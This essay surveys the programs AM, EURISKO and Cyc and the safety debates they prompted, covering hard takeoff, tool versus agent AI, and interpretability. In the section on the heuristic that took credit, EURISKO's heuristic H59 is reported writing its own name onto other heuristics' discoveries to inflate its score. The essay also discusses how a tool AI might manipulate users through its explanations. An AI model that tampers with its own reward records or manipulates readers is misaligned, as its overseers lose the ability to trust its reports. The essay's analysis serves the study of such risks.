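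EURISKO did best in Traveller and in the design of three-dimensional microchips. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports some novel devices and design rules from the microchip work. EURISKO's results in mathematics were weaker. In about 500 hours, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones. Eleven of these were useful heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

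EURISKO also needed a field where it could run its own experiments. The Traveller rules provided a complete artificial world, but most subjects don't come with one. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, points out that a program experimenting in a simulation of Newton's physics can only rediscover Newton's physics. A person also had to enter the basic concepts of each new field by hand. By 1987, Lenat blamed both programs' limits on their lack of general knowledge, which was his reason for building Cyc.

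That was his third explanation. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, Dietterich (1987) notes that Lenat had first credited AM's success to its heuristics and blamed its failure on a lack of new ones, then stressed representation, and finally turned to general knowledge. Nobody had tested any of the three properly. Dietterich suspected that interesting concepts were common among the combinations AM could form. In support, he cited a program by Weimin Shen that had rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and many of AM's other concepts by brute force, without altering the code that defined its starting concepts.

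Haase found a more specific fault in the heuristic that produced numbers. It could recognise only a few built-in ways of grouping lists, and it could do nothing further with the collections of Ts it created. AM used the heuristic only once. Haase thought a discovery program could keep making discoveries only if it could build further concepts from its new ones. This is a problem for any system meant to improve itself repeatedly, because a successful first step may not make the next one easier.

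### Did the published accounts overstate what AM did?

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of a wider problem in AI research, in which people built impressive-looking programs without stating clearly how the programs worked. They found AM's techniques obscure despite its performance. Lenat conceded that parts of his write-up were sloppy, but said he had described the program's control structure correctly.

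Some of AM's apparent insight also came from Lenat, who recognised the program's collections of Ts as numbers. He already had a good idea of what to look for. *Theory Formation* (Lenat and Cohn, 1974), a design sketch from before AM existed, lists addition, multiplication, primes and the fact that every number has a unique factorisation into primes as plausible discoveries. These are the obvious landmarks in elementary number theory, so the list doesn't show that Lenat steered AM to them, but it does make them less surprising as the output of a program whose starting concepts and heuristics he had chosen. He wrote in 1983 that AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little, because the program had started with the notion of a collection that can contain repeats, which is a natural way to represent what arithmetic works on.

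Later researchers nevertheless built on Lenat's work. *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011) acknowledges the criticism of his methods but credits him with showing that people can write heuristics for mathematical discovery in a form a program can use. Simon Colton developed the idea further in a system called HR, which did particularly well in number theory.

For decades, outsiders could not check any of this against EURISKO itself. Lenat kept the source code private and later said he no longer had a copy. Anyone who wanted to rebuild the program, which Yudkowsky warned could be dangerous, had to work from the papers. In November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, a programmer searched for file names mentioned in Lenat's thesis. White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* how this search led to Lenat's old files in SAILDART, a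 public archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. The files had been behind a password while he was alive.

Another programmer, seveno4, then got EURISKO running with almost no changes in Medley, a modern version of the Lisp system that Lenat had used. Anyone can now run it by following the instructions in the public repository for *EURISKO*. But Lenat did the tournament runs on Xerox machines, and the recovered files come from Stanford, so they may not be the version that won. Neither programmer has reported reproducing the winning fleets.

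### The heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics EURISKO created, H59, soon had a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what made it so valuable. He watched it closely and found that whenever some other part of the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO rewarded heuristics for valuable discoveries, so H59's score kept rising.

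Johnson gives a matching account, in which H59 wrote its name into the `MyCreator` slots of the best concepts. *Beyond Fixed Representations*, a 2026 paper, mentions several such parasitic heuristics. Lenat's 1983 paper on the program describes only H59, although he calls the general problem particularly hard to prevent. EURISKO's heuristics had full access to its code, so they could have altered any safeguard he wrote there. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

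Nothing in Lenat's description suggests that H59 contained a goal of getting a high score, although Johnson wrote that it had in effect "learned how to cheat". EURISKO generated many heuristics and favoured those that scored well, so a heuristic that put its name on other heuristics' work would do well whether or not anything in the program represented cheating.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from other reward hacking. Reward hacking usually means exploiting a measure that works as designed but fails to capture what the designer wanted. Wireheading is a special case in which the system interferes with the measurement itself. H59 was wireheading, because it falsified the records behind its score. As a remedy, the paper proposes building systems that cannot gain control of their own reward signals, which is what Lenat tried to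 do with his protected code. From the organisers' point of view, the ships with 101 crew were closer to ordinary reward hacking, since they followed the rules of the game in a way its designers had not intended. For Lenat, who only wanted to win, they were a success.

Under another heuristic, EURISKO was to treat all machine-created heuristics as terrible and delete them. That heuristic was one of the first it deleted, which solved the problem. Lenat called this lucky.

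EURISKO therefore shows that a symbolic program can modify itself and tamper with its own reward. The risk arose because it could write new rules and those rules had access to its scoring system. A knowledge base in which people write every rule would not have this problem in the same form. EURISKO was also small, and the harm from H59 was limited to false entries in EURISKO's own records. Lenat could read H59, but he had to watch it run before he understood its score. That would be much harder with a program that was creating thousands of heuristics with nobody checking them each morning.

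## The case that such a project could produce AGI but not friendly AI

In June 2009, while Lenat's source code for EURISKO was still private, a programmer posted *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had recently founded. The programmer complained that nobody had confirmed Lenat's results in nearly thirty years and proposed that readers write an open-source version that anyone could try. Yudkowsky objected, writing, "This is a road that does not lead to Friendly AI, only to AGI." He was glad the code was unpublished and thought rebuilding the program would not benefit humanity.

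### What the readers replied

One reader asked Yudkowsky whether he really thought AI was so easy that a program could go from impressive to catastrophic in one short step. He answered that it depended on how impressive the program was. He didn't know the range of possible self-modifying programs very well, so he saw a noticeable probability of disaster in anything even slightly better than what people had already tried. He said that if researchers kept improving such programs a little at a time, one would eventually cause a disaster, and he didn't know how many harmless ones would come first.

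Another reader found it hard to feel alarmed about AI taking over the world, given the state of the field. In 2005, leading researchers had presented a learning method at a top conference and tested it on a simulated monkey in a playroom, a five-by-five grid with a light switch and a bell. Someone else replied that a small change in design might have large effects, since humans and other great apes have very similar brains but differ enormously in what they can do.

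A third reader asked whether Yudkowsky was just applying a general rule that any AGI not designed to be friendly will be unfriendly. He said that was not exactly his reasoning, and that he objected to the way EURISKO changed itself. He thought a friendly AI would have to modify itself precisely, which would require its designers to have a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying. He had in mind something like probability theory and decision theory, but more powerful. EURISKO had no such theory behind it and kept whatever worked. He considered it a first step in a dangerous direction, but did not claim it had gone far enough to be dangerous.

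Several readers thought people would have to experiment before they could have such a theory. One reader mocked ad hoc AI by comparing it to designing aircraft by adding wings and feathers until something flew. Another replied that inventors had built aeroplanes before they had a full theory of flight. That is a fair point as long as people survive their failures and can learn from them, but Yudkowsky was worried about a failure that nobody would survive.

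Another proposal was to make the experiment safe by restricting the program to mathematics. It would output only proofs, run inside formally verified software, and lose its memory after every run. One objection was that if the program worked, people would have a strong incentive to adapt it to less restricted tasks. The proposer replied that this was an argument against working on any kind of AI.

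Some readers didn't believe that EURISKO had worked as advertised, but Yudkowsky thought a rebuilt EURISKO might be dangerous. *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a LessWrong post from October 2013, suggests a compromise of trying to match Lenat's tournament wins with publicly known methods.

### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky left much of his reasoning unstated in the thread. A fuller version might run like this:

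1. By piling up heuristics and keeping whatever works, people can make a program more capable without understanding why it works.
2. Good goals do not come with capability.
3. People who do not understand a system cannot reliably give it good goals or keep those goals intact as it changes.
4. A system that improves itself may leave little time to correct it.
5. So if this route ever led to AGI, the result would probably be unsafe.

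The conclusion is conditional, so a person can accept it and still think the route leads nowhere.

There is good evidence that capable systems can arise without anyone understanding how they work, but most of it comes from outside symbolic AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, as one reader remarked in the thread. Engineers have since trained neural networks to do many things that nobody knows how to program by hand. Heuristic search has a much weaker record. The high score of the heuristic H59 puzzled Lenat, but H59 had not made EURISKO more capable. Haase wrote that after AM "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Nobody has shown that a growing collection of symbolic heuristics can become generally intelligent.

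The weak form of the claim about goals, that capability doesn't guarantee good ones, is easy to defend, because a program can get better at pursuing any goal. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), thought that "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry about AI, since no creature or group is automatically nice. He said Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible, though only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that only probabilities matter.

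Yudkowsky thought designers needed a precise theory partly because small risks accumulate when a system repeatedly changes itself. Suppose a system changes itself a billion times, and each change has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals. The probability that the goals survive is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 37 percent. If the risk per change is one in a million, the goals have practically no chance of surviving. Yudkowsky concluded that a system must not run a separate risk with each change. He hoped that exact methods could avoid this, because computer chips behave predictably.

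The calculation assumes that nothing ever repairs a mistake. EURISKO did repair some. For instance, it tried out its altered heuristic H12′, found it useless and deleted it. Checks like this would make the risk much smaller, but they catch only faults the tests can detect, and EURISKO's own scoring system rewarded H59 for false entries.

The claim that there may be little time for correction is the most disputed. *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, a 1998 mailing-list post that appears to be Yudkowsky's, treats self-improvement as something like a chain reaction, which continues only if each gain in intelligence is enough to sustain it. Suppose the first improvement adds 10 points to a measure of ability. If each later improvement is half as large as the one before, the total stays below 20 points, but if each is 10 percent larger, the fiftieth alone adds more than 1,000.

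This explains how a program could stall for years and then improve rapidly after a modest change, but it doesn't show that one will. The ratio between successive improvements may fall as the easy ones run out, which is roughly what happened to AM and EURISKO. The example also leaves out how long each improvement takes. If each one requires months of experiments, people have time to step in.

One sceptic in the 2009 thread doubted that a program could even test an improved version of itself. The new version's most important ability would be designing the next version, which would also need testing, and so on without end. Another reader answered that the program could instead give its successor problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. This seems right for testing ability, but it is less reassuring about goals, because a successor could solve every problem correctly and still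 have the wrong goals.

The conclusion depends on several premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. A reader in the thread reasoned this way against a rival argument, which held that fear of unfriendly AI might doom civilisation by discouraging research it needed. The reader split that argument into six claims, gave them probabilities of 50, 90, 90, 10, 1 and 5 percent, and multiplied these to get about 1 in 50,000. By the same method, someone who is 70 percent confident in each of Yudkowsky's four premises, and treats them as independent, should be 24 percent confident in all four together. That is well short of "probably", but still alarming for a project that was likely to succeed.

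### How this fits with his verdict on GOFAI

In 2008, Yudkowsky dismissed GOFAI as a route to general intelligence. A year later, he warned people against a path to AGI that began with a symbolic program from around 1980.

Yudkowsky had different kinds of program in mind. His complaint that the people who type in the knowledge do most of the thinking in GOFAI applies best to a static knowledge base. EURISKO also wrote and tested its own rules, and such a search could in principle find things no person had put in. Yudkowsky did not think EURISKO itself had come close. He wrote in 2008 that it lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search, and that its access to its own heuristics had therefore achieved nothing.

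Someone who expects a project to fail can still object to it because of what would happen if it succeeded. Curiosity hardly justifies rebuilding an old program if there is a one-in-a-million chance that it would kill everyone. Nearly seven billion people were alive in 2009, so that chance amounts to almost 7,000 expected deaths.

But the one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and the argument depends on a probability that someone has good reason to believe. Yudkowsky reportedly said that, given what people knew when Lenat first ran EURISKO, there was about a 5 percent chance that it would take off. Its failure to do so is weak evidence against him, because something with a 5 percent chance of happening usually doesn't happen. The way EURISKO failed is better evidence. Its changes to long heuristics were nearly always useless, and its attempts to rewrite its own main loops always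 caused bugs, so it was nowhere near a chain reaction. Since programmers recovered the code in 2023, people have been able to run it on far faster computers, with no reported harm.

The argument from small probabilities also applies to many programs besides EURISKO. One reader in the thread thought the next dangerous step could just as well be someone running a neural network on a supercomputer. AI's later progress was closer to this than to a revival of EURISKO. If every program slightly better than its predecessors carries a noticeable risk, researchers need to know how the risks differ before they can choose between projects. Yudkowsky tried to explain the difference by distinguishing precise from ad hoc self-modification, but his distinction relied on a theory that nobody had yet worked out.

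### Why Yudkowsky wanted safety to come first

Yudkowsky once wanted to build AGI as fast as possible. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls believing that if humanity survived long enough to create superhuman AI, that AI would be too intelligent to go wrong. By 2001, when he published *Creating Friendly AI*, he saw friendliness as a problem to solve but still didn't feel that failure was a real possibility.

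In late 2002 he looked back at the designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, to the extent they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have been fatal. He had never had any code to run, and he thought it would be vain to say he had almost destroyed the world. But he had meant to build the system and switch it on, and had worked out careful arguments for taking the risk.

He decided that only one rule could have saved him from his own ignorance: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." Being more careful than rival projects was not enough, because even the best available project could kill everyone. He therefore thought safety had to shape the design from the start. If a system's basic design determines whether it can improve itself without losing its goals, a team that leaves goals until the end may have to start again. He admitted that the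 rule was hard to follow in a field where people lose status by saying they are not ready to write code.

The essay explains well how Yudkowsky came to his view, but it gives other people little reason to share it. His early designs were never close to working, so no one can check what they would have done.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in the comments that the strategy was risky in practice. He thought anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, in which case the cautious team would lose the race. Another commenter replied that getting there faster is pointless unless the outcome is good. That is a sound reason for the cautious team not to rush, but it doesn't help if a careless team finishes first.

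One suggestion was to put a cautious team's theory of friendliness into another team's AGI. Yudkowsky later doubted that friendliness could be plugged into an AI that wasn't designed for it. He suspected that anyone who worked on this in enough detail would soon give up, because it would look harder than building the surrounding AI themselves. A project built like EURISKO would be an especially poor candidate, because it might have no clear place to put a goal and no assurance that the goal would survive the next round of changes.

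Another commenter doubted that theory and construction could be separate stages. A numerical overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the memory set aside for it, might change the value a system assigns to cheesecake from 0.001 to 10⁵⁰. A complete solution would therefore have to cover the code and hardware as well as the theory, and anyone who had all that would already have an AGI.

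### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI, objected to the argument. His project, OpenCog, was open source and stored much of its knowledge explicitly. Yudkowsky's institute had helped fund it in 2008, and Goertzel had held the title of director of research there. After he blogged about his work in 2010, commenters told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody.

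Goertzel (2010) replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" was that building advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe, or something close to it, would very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but thought this was very different from showing that it was likely. He said he had never found a clear written argument for the stronger claim, so he assembled one from four parts:

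- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff, meaning a rapid and massive rise in intelligence through self-improvement, is fairly likely.
- A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably friendly design will probably lead to an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

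Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from these claims. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, although he thought great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings. He doubted that human values were fragile, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before a system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress toward that level to be fairly gradual.

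Designers don't pick minds at random, so the first claim matters only if their choices have little effect on a system's goals. Yudkowsky's criticism of EURISKO suggests one way this could happen. People who keep whatever works, without knowing why it works, are selecting for performance and may have little idea what else they are selecting. The better the builders of a project like OpenCog understand the parts they put in, the weaker this reason for worry is.

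Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof about a physical machine depends on assumptions about physics that might be wrong, and nobody knew how to define "friendliness" precisely enough to prove anything about it. He considered GOLEM, a design he had sketched, closer to provable safety than anything the institute had published, but it needed far too much computing power. He suspected that any AGI efficient enough to build would be somewhat unpredictable.

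He proposed starting with modest systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from what they observed, and humanity would then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. In the meantime, he was more worried about malicious people using early AGIs. He also thought delay would do harm, because advanced AGI could help cure diseases that were killing people.

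In a later discussion of safeguards for heuristic AGIs, Yudkowsky said many people had shown him ideas they thought might have a 40 percent chance of working, but he could see that the ideas had no chance. He didn't know how to make a mass of self-modifying heuristics friendly once it was taking off, and he thought people who proposed to do it hadn't looked closely enough to see the difficulty. Others in the discussion accepted this but questioned whether a takeoff would soon follow the first AGI. If it didn't, imperfect safeguards might hold long enough for people to finish a design they could trust.

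Goertzel's plan depends on the same question. He acknowledged that anyone who accepted the Scary Idea would consider his early systems too dangerous to study, because one might take off during the research. Researchers have since spent years studying increasingly capable language models without one taking off, which favours his expectation of gradual progress. It is less clear whether lessons from systems people can correct will apply to a system beyond their control.

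## The case that such projects are harmless

Yudkowsky didn't want anyone to rebuild EURISKO, but in a 2008 exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he wrote that he feared Cyc no more than a dictionary program with a lot of words in it. Hanson thought Cyc was harmless for a different reason. He found it hard to see how a system that only draws conclusions and asks questions could be very dangerous, however much knowledge it contained.

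Yudkowsky thought Cyc was harmless because it would fail, while Hanson thought the kind of system it was would make it harmless even if it worked. People often conflate these arguments, which support different conclusions.

### Harmless by failure

The risk of disaster from a project is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the chance that success leads to disaster. Suppose someone gives a project like Cyc one chance in a thousand of producing AGI, and gives such an AGI a 50 percent chance of being disastrous. The risk is then one in 2,000. If new evidence cuts the chance of success to one in a million, the risk falls to one in two million, but the 50 percent stays the same. Cyc's poor record is therefore no evidence about what a successful project of the same kind would do.

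Supporters of such a project can't argue that it is harmless because it will never reach general intelligence while promising investors that it will.

Yudkowsky's reassurance also depended on Cyc's builders keeping their current architecture. He complained that Cyc had no probabilistic reasoning, decision theory, sensing or acting. A team that was stuck might well try adding some of these, and his reassurance would then no longer apply, even if most of the knowledge base stayed the same.

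### Harmless by design

Hanson's argument is more interesting because it applies even if the system works. The best case for his argument is that such a system has no goals in the outside world and no way to act there, that its knowledge grows slowly, and that no single insight will suddenly make it far more capable.

When a user asks Cyc what things are green, the inference engine looks for matching statements and stops when it has found them or run out of time. Nothing in that search favours one state of the world over another. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar point about AI in general in 2012. His example, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such a system a tool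 rather than an agent.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, quotes Karnofsky's account of how tools differ from agents. Both first calculate which action, A, would maximise some quantity, P, given the data they have. An agent then carries out A, while a tool writes a readable summary of the calculation, including A and its probable consequences. The tool is not instructed to word its summary in whatever way would raise P, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception. He contrasted this with an oracle, which in the discussions he had seen meant an AI with goals of its own that people confine to answering questions. He thought a tool would not need confining, because it has no motives.

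Cyc also had no body, and a person had to read each conclusion, decide whether to believe it and then act on it. Liu estimates that its number of assertions doubled only about every six years. At that rate, a system with a tenth of the knowledge it needed would take about 20 years to acquire the rest, which leaves a lot of time to notice problems. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said he expected concrete signs of trouble from AI before it was too late to respond.

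Hanson didn't think a single discovery would change this. In a 2010 essay that he and Yudkowsky reprint, he imagines someone finding a deep theory of cities. The land around New York was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because people want to be near one another, and nobody really understands why the city works so well. A group with the right theory might design a much better city, make trillions from the land and use the money to conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, because a good city depends on getting many details right. Hanson thought the same was true of minds.

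He also gave a historical example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If a head start with self-improving tools were enough to leave everyone else behind, his team would have had an excellent chance of doing so. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

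Yudkowsky replied that inventing better tools doesn't rewire the inventor's brain, whereas an AI could rewrite the code it thinks with. An AI asked to design a better way of storing memories can install the result in itself and then be better at its next task, which might be another redesign. Cyc did nothing like this, because programmers wrote its reasoning modules. Hanson's example is therefore more reassuring about Cyc than about AI in general.

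Slow growth is also less reassuring than it looks, because Lenat meant it to end. According to Liu, Lenat predicted in 2001 that Cyc would learn by reading and talking to people, and that by 2011 it would have learned everything humanity knows. If his plan had worked, people would have had far less time to notice problems than Cyc's actual growth suggests. Yudkowsky used the term "resource overhang" for a large stock of something useful that a system can suddenly start to exploit. Human writing turned out to be one, and language models learned from it far faster than ontologists could enter knowledge by hand.

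### Choosing what to say and what to ask

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argued that Karnofsky had made the second step, summarising the result for the user, sound much easier than it is. The chess program Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to check even that the protein would fold as promised. To be useful, the system would have to pick out the few things that would leave the user well informed. It would need to model the user, predict how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs, and choose the best one.

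If the score measures how well things turn out, a false explanation could score higher than a true one whenever believing it would lead the user to do what the system rates as good. Branwen also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worries that a system built to answer accurately might manipulate people into asking easy questions, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict.

Cyc largely escapes this objection. It explains an answer by listing the steps of its deduction and doesn't search for the wording most likely to change a reader's mind. But Project Halo's graders found its explanations hard to follow for the same reason. A developer who wanted to fix that might well give Cyc a model of its readers, which would bring it closer to the system Yudkowsky described. Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had shown only that certain powerful tools would be dangerous.

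Hanson's harmless system could also ask questions, and choosing a good question takes some planning. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each experiment shows only whether the material melts at one temperature. Ten experiments can find it to within one degree if the system always tries the middle of the remaining range, while picking temperatures at random would take about 2,000. Branwen uses results like this to argue that AI systems will learn better if they can choose their own data. The choice is harmless in this example, but a system that needs people to run its experiments partly decides what those people do next.

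Cyc made choices of this kind on a small scale. *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001) describes a staff member spending hours entering assertions and answering Cyc's requests for clarification. By 2005 Cycorp had also built a program for intelligence analysts that worked out which facts about a person or group were missing, wrote search phrases, sent them to Google and read the results. Lenat told Hiltzik that Cyc "has goals, long- and short-range", though he added that it didn't care about things the way people do. He may have meant tasks like these, which are far more modest than a plan to change the world. Still, asking is not sharply distinct from acting. Hanson himself wrote "Conversation is action" in the 2008 exchange, while defending Cyc against the charge that it could do very little.

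### Answers and the people who act on them

Much of Cyc's work was for people with a lot of power to act. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) reports that about half of the company's revenue since 1996 had come from US government agencies. In July 1998 the Pentagon gave Cyc and a dozen other AI systems 300 pages of data, then asked them a series of complicated strategic questions. Cycorp said that Cyc scored better than all the others combined.

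Liu lists a $9.8 million award in 2003 from Total Information Awareness, a US surveillance programme. The award paid for a prototype database and a system that could pick out the phone-calling patterns of possible terrorists overseas. Northwestern University's *Analogy, Knowledge Integration, and Task Modeling Tools for Intelligence Analysts* describes another project, which Lenat led with two professors, to help analysts use precedents and combine information from scattered sources.

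All of this required Cyc only to answer questions. It could give an analyst a name, a date or a pattern, and the government could then put someone under surveillance or arrest them. Cycorp's search program shows how mistakes might enter this process. In a test on 24 famous people, the program considered 137 distinct statements and wrongly accepted 37 of them, or 27 percent. It also risked confusing the militant group Abu Sayyaf with an American firm that had the same initials, and so identifying the firm's founder as the founder of a terrorist group. The engineers added a check to prevent this. There is no well-known case of such an error harming anyone, but intelligence agencies rarely publish their mistakes.

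Even correct answers from a system with no goals can be dangerous, because people can use them to do harm. In a 2006 talk, Lenat showed Cyc working out which American city would be most vulnerable to an anthrax attack in summer. The answer could help health officials prepare, but it could also help an attacker choose a target. Bostrom had a similar worry that far more capable systems could, through their answers, give enormous power to whoever controlled them.

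### From answering to acting

Having a person approve every answer is slow. In Branwen's example, a human supervisor takes up half the time a share-trading system needs for each decision, so even infinitely fast software could only double the system's speed. Branwen also describes a form of chess that people play with help from programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later the players mainly picked from the programs' suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Once people add more errors than they catch, a company has a strong incentive to let the software act alone, especially if its competitors already do.

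Karnofsky expected AGI to be a tool by default, since every application he knew of seemed to work that way. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without human approval, as when a car adjusts its fuel mixture or a computer reallocates its memory.

For a while, language models seemed to support Karnofsky, because they could discuss almost any subject but did nothing except reply. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a chatbot in November 2022. Less than four months later, it announced plug-ins that let ChatGPT browse the web and run code. In January 2025 it released Operator, an agent that could fill in forms and order groceries through a web browser.

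In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using whatever accounts the user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026). On December 2, just over four years after ChatGPT first appeared, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

Language models went quickly from answering questions to working as agents, partly because they produce text in both roles. An agent writes some of its text as commands for another program to carry out, rather than as answers for a person to read. Developers have trained models to do this better, but they didn't have to start again with a different kind of AI.

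Cyc's conclusions are already in a formal language, so in principle they would not be hard to connect to other software. In 2016 MIT Technology Review reported that Lucid, a company marketing Cyc, was developing a personal assistant with Cyc's general knowledge. As early as 2001, Lenat evidently expected systems like Cyc to act in the physical world. He told Hiltzik that automated systems could take on life-and-death responsibilities, and asked whether anyone would want a robot at home that didn't understand the relative value of a moth and a baby.

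### What survives of Hanson's argument

Hanson's claim applied only "as long as" Cyc was limited to conclusions and questions. Within those limits, much of his argument holds up. A deductive system that doesn't choose its answers for their effect on the reader has no reason to manipulate anyone. If it also has no access to other software, it can do harm only through people who use its answers. This limit protects people less when they have to take an answer on trust than when they can easily check it, for instance by running a proof through a proof checker.

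However, most of this safety comes from the limits on the system, and little comes from its hand-written knowledge. A language model that could only answer questions would have much of the same safety, although it would be harder to tell how it chose its answers. Cyc would lose much of its safety if someone gave it control of a bank account. The recent history of language models suggests that a company will remove such limits once its system is useful enough to make that profitable. Anyone who relies on Hanson's argument for a future project therefore needs some reason to think its owners would behave differently.

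## The case that explicitly designed systems would be easier to make safe

Once a company lets an AI system act, its safety depends more on how it works than on the limits around it. Some researchers think this favours systems that people design part by part. They claim that people could read such a system and see what it will do, and that mathematicians could prove it will stay within set bounds. Either claim could be true without the other, since a proof checker can confirm a property of a program too long for anyone to read, and a person can read every line of a short program without being able to prove how it will behave.

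### A causal model without its labels

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the claim about reading. Wentworth, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, starts with a causal model of the kind Judea Pearl uses. The season affects how often it rains and how often someone runs the sprinkler. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery:

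```
season    -> rain
season    -> sprinkler
rain      -> wet
sprinkler -> wet
wet       -> slippery
```

To complete the model, a programmer adds probabilities, such as the chance that the pavement is wet if it has rained and the sprinkler is off. If each variable has only two values, 11 numbers are enough. The model can then answer questions such as how likely it is to have rained, given that the pavement is slippery. It looks very easy to understand. Now replace the names with arbitrary ones:

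```
G1 -> G2
G1 -> G3
G2 -> G4
G3 -> G4
G4 -> G5
```

The model still gives the same numerical answers, but it is no longer obvious what G2 is. The arrows hardly help because, as Wentworth points out, the same diagram could describe his sleep: the season affects the temperature of his room and how much he exercises, both affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how much he gets done the next day. To find out what G2 stands for, someone would have to observe what it tracks in the world.

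Wentworth uses this kind of renaming, which McDermott had used against claims that programs understood things, to challenge claims that people understand programs. He argues that checking whether a node labeled "tree" really tracks trees is no easier than the same task in a neural network, where researchers look for a unit that becomes active whenever the input contains a tree. He suggests that we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody looks at one and assumes they know what its parts mean.

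A label can mislead people. Suppose the `rain` variable gets its value from a moisture sensor, and a gardener moves the sprinkler next to that sensor. The variable now responds mostly to the sprinkler but is still named `rain`, so anyone who trusts the name will misread the model's conclusions.

### Meanings that people assigned

Several readers replied that this argument works better against learned models than against hand-written ones. One pointed out that people could build a legible neural network too, by deciding in advance what each unit will stand for and then choosing the weights to match. Developers instead train the network and try to work out afterwards what its units do. On this view, whether a system is designed or trained matters more than whether it uses logic or a network.

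This is a good reply on behalf of Cyc. An ontologist who enters `(genls OakLeaf Leaf)` knows what both terms are supposed to mean and uses them that way in other assertions. A later reader only has to check that the system still uses the terms as its authors intended, which is much easier than working out their meanings from scratch.

Making an explicitly designed system safe still takes work, and it gets harder when much of the system is program code, as in Cyc, or when the program writes some of its own rules, as EURISKO did.

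Another reader argued that an explicit design limits how a system can think. A program that reasons with a causal model combines probabilities by a known method, so its designers know from the start what kind of calculation it is doing, even if they don't know what the model's nodes stand for. If researchers discovered that a neural network was reasoning this way over a huge causal model, they would count it as major progress, even if they couldn't yet read the model.

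This argument is the most persuasive of the replies because it doesn't depend on labels and applies to Cyc as well. Even if the names were scrambled, an investigator could trace a false conclusion back to the premise that caused it.

Wentworth accepted that a probabilistic model may be easier to read than a neural network that does the same job, or may grow larger before people can no longer follow it. But he thought that most of the work is connecting a system's internal parts to things in the world, and that this problem is basically the same for both.

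### Does legibility survive at the scale of AGI?

Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, agreed with much of Wentworth's argument but thought the title was too strong. A system that needs 5 unlabelled numbers for a task is clearly easier to understand than one that needs 5,000. The ratio is the same between a trillion and a quadrillion, but nobody could understand either system.

Byrnes expects AGI to be more like the second pair. A general system would have to know that tyres are usually black, that some people think it is bad taste to wear white after Labor Day, and that a certain inequality is worth trying on a certain type of maths problem. Much of its knowledge would have no existing name. Byrnes asks how anyone would put English labels on the intuitions the physicist Edward Witten uses to think about mathematics.

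A researcher in probabilistic programming, which uses programs that include random choices, was more hopeful. A learning system can search among programs built from parts that people already understand, as one system did to model handwritten characters. The researcher also listed large symbolic models that people wrote: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for producing images, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. These may be too complex for any one person to understand fully, but they are useful and far more readable than a neural network.

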